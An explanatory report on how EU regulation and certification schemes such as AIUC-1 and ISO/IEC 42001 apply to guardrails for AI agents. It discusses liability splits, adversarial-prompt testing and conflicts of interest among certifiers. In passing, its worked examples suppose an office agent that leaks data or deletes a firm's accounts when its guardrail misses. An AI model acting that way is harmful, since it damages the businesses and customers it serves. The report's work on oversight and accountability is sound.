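The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its main requirements on "high-risk" AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act from 27 July 2026 and redefined "safety component". A safety component is now a part of a product or AI system whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them.

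The provider, the company that puts the AI system on the market, determines the system's purpose. The Omnibus excludes tools for efficiency or quality control, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier therefore can't avoid the rules just by describing its guardrail as such a tool.

The office guardrail might even meet this definition, if deleting a firm's accounts counts as damage to property. That would change little, because an AI safety component is high-risk only in certain places. One is a product, such as many medical devices, that needs an outside assessment under other EU laws. Another is the management of critical infrastructure, which is among the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The position for different guardrails is roughly as follows:

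| What the guarded agent does | Machinery Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Files documents and issues refunds | Does not apply | The guardrail is not high-risk |
| Screens job applicants | Does not apply | The agent is high-risk, and its provider needs a written agreement with the guardrail's supplier |
| Steers a warehouse robot | Applies if the supplier sells the guardrail separately | Equivalent rules are due through the Machinery Regulation |
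| Helps run an electricity supply | Does not normally apply | The guardrail is high-risk if it is an AI safety component |
| Controls a medical device | Does not normally apply | The guardrail may be high-risk, depending on the device |

Most guardrails for office work, programming and customer service therefore fall outside both laws, however much damage a miss could do to the business.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. A supplier that has sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same type without meeting the new rules until it significantly changes the design. This exception could give suppliers a reason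 to leave an old guardrail unchanged when they should improve it.

The Machinery Regulation alone will contain the requirements for high-risk AI in machines. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German body that represents occupational safety in standards work, describes this change as having long been contentious. The European Commission must write the requirements so that they apply by August 2028. According to EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, there are no harmonised machinery standards that address AI yet. In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act.

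### What a supplier must tell the integrator

The supplier of a guardrail that is not itself high-risk can still have legal duties if an integrator builds the guardrail into a high-risk system. If the wholesaler's agent also screened job applicants, for example, the agent's provider and the guardrail's supplier would have to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier would give. The Omnibus made a breach of this duty punishable by a fine. The duty starts with the other high-risk rules, which for recruitment is in December 2027.

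The duty does not cover tools and components that a supplier publishes under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models. It may therefore not cover guardrail models like those that OpenAI and IBM let anyone download. An integrator who uses one may have no legal right to the missing detection rates and has to measure them.

A different rule applies when another company changes an existing AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then hand over technical documentation, disclose "known limitations and failure modes", and give access for testing. This information is close to what a safety manual should contain. But the provider can avoid the duty by clearly stating that its system may not be turned into a high-risk one. Limiting disclosure to known problems is also a weakness, because a supplier that does little testing will find few of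 them.

Since 2 December 2026, EU law has banned image generators that can foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless they have reasonable and adequate safeguards. The Omnibus gives "runtime prompt guardrails" as one example. The safeguards must demonstrably prevent the harm or make it sufficiently unlikely in the specific system, so a provider could not comply simply by buying a guardrail that had done well elsewhere.

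### Certificates for agents and companies

The best-known private scheme for agents is AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by a startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* counts more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and data privacy. According to the scheme's text as reproduced by LatticeFlow AI, one control requires real-time filtering of inputs, and another requires safeguards that restrict an agent's actions to those "consistent with operational context and declared objectives". A company therefore needs guardrails to get its agent certified, but the guardrails do not receive a certificate of their own.

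AIUC-1 applies to a named agent system, but assessors also examine the organisation behind it. According to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI audits the organisation's governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

Sensiba, another audit firm, says that in the technical part an auditor reviews the production code, configuration and logs, and the agent is then tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists third-party tests of the agent's outputs and tool calls at least every three months. The certificate lasts 12 months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a seller of customer-service agents. Cursor, whose coding agent is certified, adds that AIUC updates the standard every quarter.

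Quarterly tests are an advantage when models change often. But if a company changes its agent's model every month, the tests may cover only one version in three. Adversarial prompts also measure resistance to attack better than they measure ordinary mistakes, such as paying the same refund twice.

Cursor's product includes its own rules and an automatic review of actions. If these safeguards stop an attack during the assessment, that is evidence that they protect Cursor's agent, but not that they would protect another company's agent. A guardrail supplier can fairly tell buyers that a certified agent uses its product, but not that the agent's certification covers the product.

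ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, is further still from the guardrail, because it certifies how an organisation manages AI. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes an audit in two stages, first of documents and then of how the management system works in practice. The main schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | What it certifies | How often assessors return |
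|---|---|---|
| Third-party assessment under the Machinery Regulation | A safety component or machine | Depends on the procedure |
| AIUC-1 | A named agent system, together with the company's controls | Tests at least quarterly, full audit yearly |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Yearly checks, new certificate after three years |

The closest official step in the second half of 2026 was a new list of codes in the Omnibus. National authorities will use the codes to record which kinds of AI each notified body is competent to assess. One code covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI", but none covers guardrails. The code for agentic AI does not create a certificate for agents in general, because notified bodies assess only high-risk systems, and the list currently covers only the biometric uses in Annex III.

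### Three ways to divide responsibility

Where the law doesn't assign responsibility for a miss, the supplier and the integrator have to decide between themselves who answers for it. The supplier might guarantee only the component, the integrator might answer for everything, or they might split the duties by contract.

A supplier that guarantees only the component is promising something it can test. It knows the guardrail's weak spots better than anyone, but it also writes the conditions, and it gains from every condition that a customer is likely to break. Suppose each of the office contract's nine conditions has a 95% chance of holding at a given firm, independently of the others. The chance that all nine hold is

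0.95⁹ = 0.63.

At more than a third of such firms, the supplier could answer a complaint by pointing to a broken condition, even one unrelated to the miss. The supplier can state this kind of assumption openly in the manual and still use it as a defense later.

Making the integrator answer for everything gives the duty to the party that knows the agent's tools, its demands and the harm a miss would cause. Similarly, under EU law, the manufacturer of a complete machine takes responsibility for its compliance by signing the declaration of conformity. The integrator has good reason to check the assumptions if it has to pay for the harm. If the harm falls mainly on customers who never find out, ignoring an inconvenient assumption may be cheaper.

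The supplier has little reason to disclose the guardrail's weaknesses. Suppose it knows that the guardrail catches only 60% of data leaks with the mail program that the wholesaler's agent uses. With three attempted leaks in ten weeks at €5,000 each, the expected loss is €6,000 instead of the €1,500 that a 90% rate implies, a difference of about €23,000 a year. If the supplier would lose the sale by disclosing this and pays nothing if it keeps quiet, only its honesty or concern for its reputation protects the wholesaler.

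A contract can make each party responsible for what it knows. The Machinery Regulation's rules on partly completed machinery, such as a robot arm that has no task yet, are a model for this. The maker has to meet the requirements relevant to the part, except those that "can only be fulfilled at the time of the incorporation". It supplies assembly instructions and a declaration taking responsibility for its share. These rules do not cover guardrails, but a guardrail supplier and an integrator could copy the arrangement.

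A promise about a rate is hard to enforce. A guardrail that catches exactly 90% of leaks has a 27% chance of missing at least one of three, so a single miss does not show that the supplier broke its promise. A broken condition is much easier to prove, which favours the supplier in any dispute. To offset this, the contract could require both parties to preserve the guardrail version and the logs after a miss, and to have an outsider repeat the wholesaler's test with 50 staged leaks. The supplier would pay if the guardrail missed ten or more, which would rarely happen at a true rate of 90%.

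The contract should also make the supplier liable for a miss unless a broken condition contributed to it. Otherwise, the supplier benefits from adding conditions that have nothing to do with safety.

| Arrangement | Who has the information | Who gains by hiding or ignoring an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier guarantees only the component | The supplier knows the weak spots, but not this agent's demands | The supplier, by adding conditions that customers will probably break |
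| Integrator answers for everything | The integrator knows the agent, but not the supplier's failed tests | The supplier, by keeping quiet; the integrator too, if others bear the harm |
| Contract splits the duties | Each party answers for what it knows | Either party, wherever the contract is vague or nobody checks |

The split gives the best incentives of the three but takes the most work, and a small firm may have to accept the supplier's terms. Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tells auditors to confirm that the customer's contracts contain audit requirements for its vendors and that the customer's policy states the cloud provider's responsibilities. A buyer with little bargaining power can at least ask for both.

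A contract binds only the companies that sign it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and lets an injured person claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the whole product. The component's maker can escape liability by showing that the defect came from the larger product's design or from instructions given by that product's maker. The directive does not compensate companies, so if the guardrail let the agent delete the wholesaler's accounts, the wholesaler would still depend on its contract.

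### Certifiers whom the supplier pays

Buyers who cannot judge a supplier's claims may want an outsider to check them. The supplier usually pays for this, partly because it can spread the cost across its customers. If an assessment costs €100,000 and a thousand firms use the guardrail, the supplier can add €100 to each firm's bill, whereas no single firm would pay for the whole assessment. The supplier can also give one certifier access to code and failed tests that it would not show to a thousand customers.

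The objection is that a certifier depends on the companies it judges. Zeltser notes that under AIUC-1 the company being certified chooses its auditor and which agent the auditor assesses, and that the scheme does not define "AI agent". Auditors compete for repeat business, so a strict one may lose customers to a lenient one.

AIUC's own position raises further doubts, because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to companies that hold them. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says AIUC's team also helps companies find and close gaps before the audit. This probably makes the agents safer, but it means AIUC later tests the results of its own advice.

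Companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them, and Zeltser points out that this arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies had long-established reputations to lose, so a certifier's concern for its reputation is not enough by itself to ensure accurate certification.

AIUC's founders reply that a rating agency did not have to pay when a bond failed, whereas AIUC would bear losses on certified agents through its insurance business. This is a good argument if AIUC does bear the losses. But AIUC earns a commission instead of carrying the full underwriting risk, according to *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing. A commission gives AIUC a reason to sell more policies and less reason to refuse a doubtful agent. Even an insurer that paid every claim would care only about insured harm, and might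 overlook harm to people who never claim.

Notified bodies under EU law also charge the manufacturers they assess, but a national authority designates them and can withdraw the designation, while AIUC approves its own auditors. Under public oversight, a certifier can lose its designation as well as a customer, but this works only if the authority checks the certifier's work.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a stronger remedy. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system on a random group of factories. The experiment assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from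 a common fund, and had other teams repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports. They became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which of them mattered most. Measuring smoke is also simpler than deciding whether a refund was improper. But a registry of certified guardrails could copy most of the system. Suppliers would still pay, but into a common fund, and the registry would assign a certifier to each supplier and have a second certifier repeat a sample of the tests. Until such a registry exists, a buyer can ask the supplier who chose the certifier, who chose the test cases, and whether the certifier helped build what it tested.
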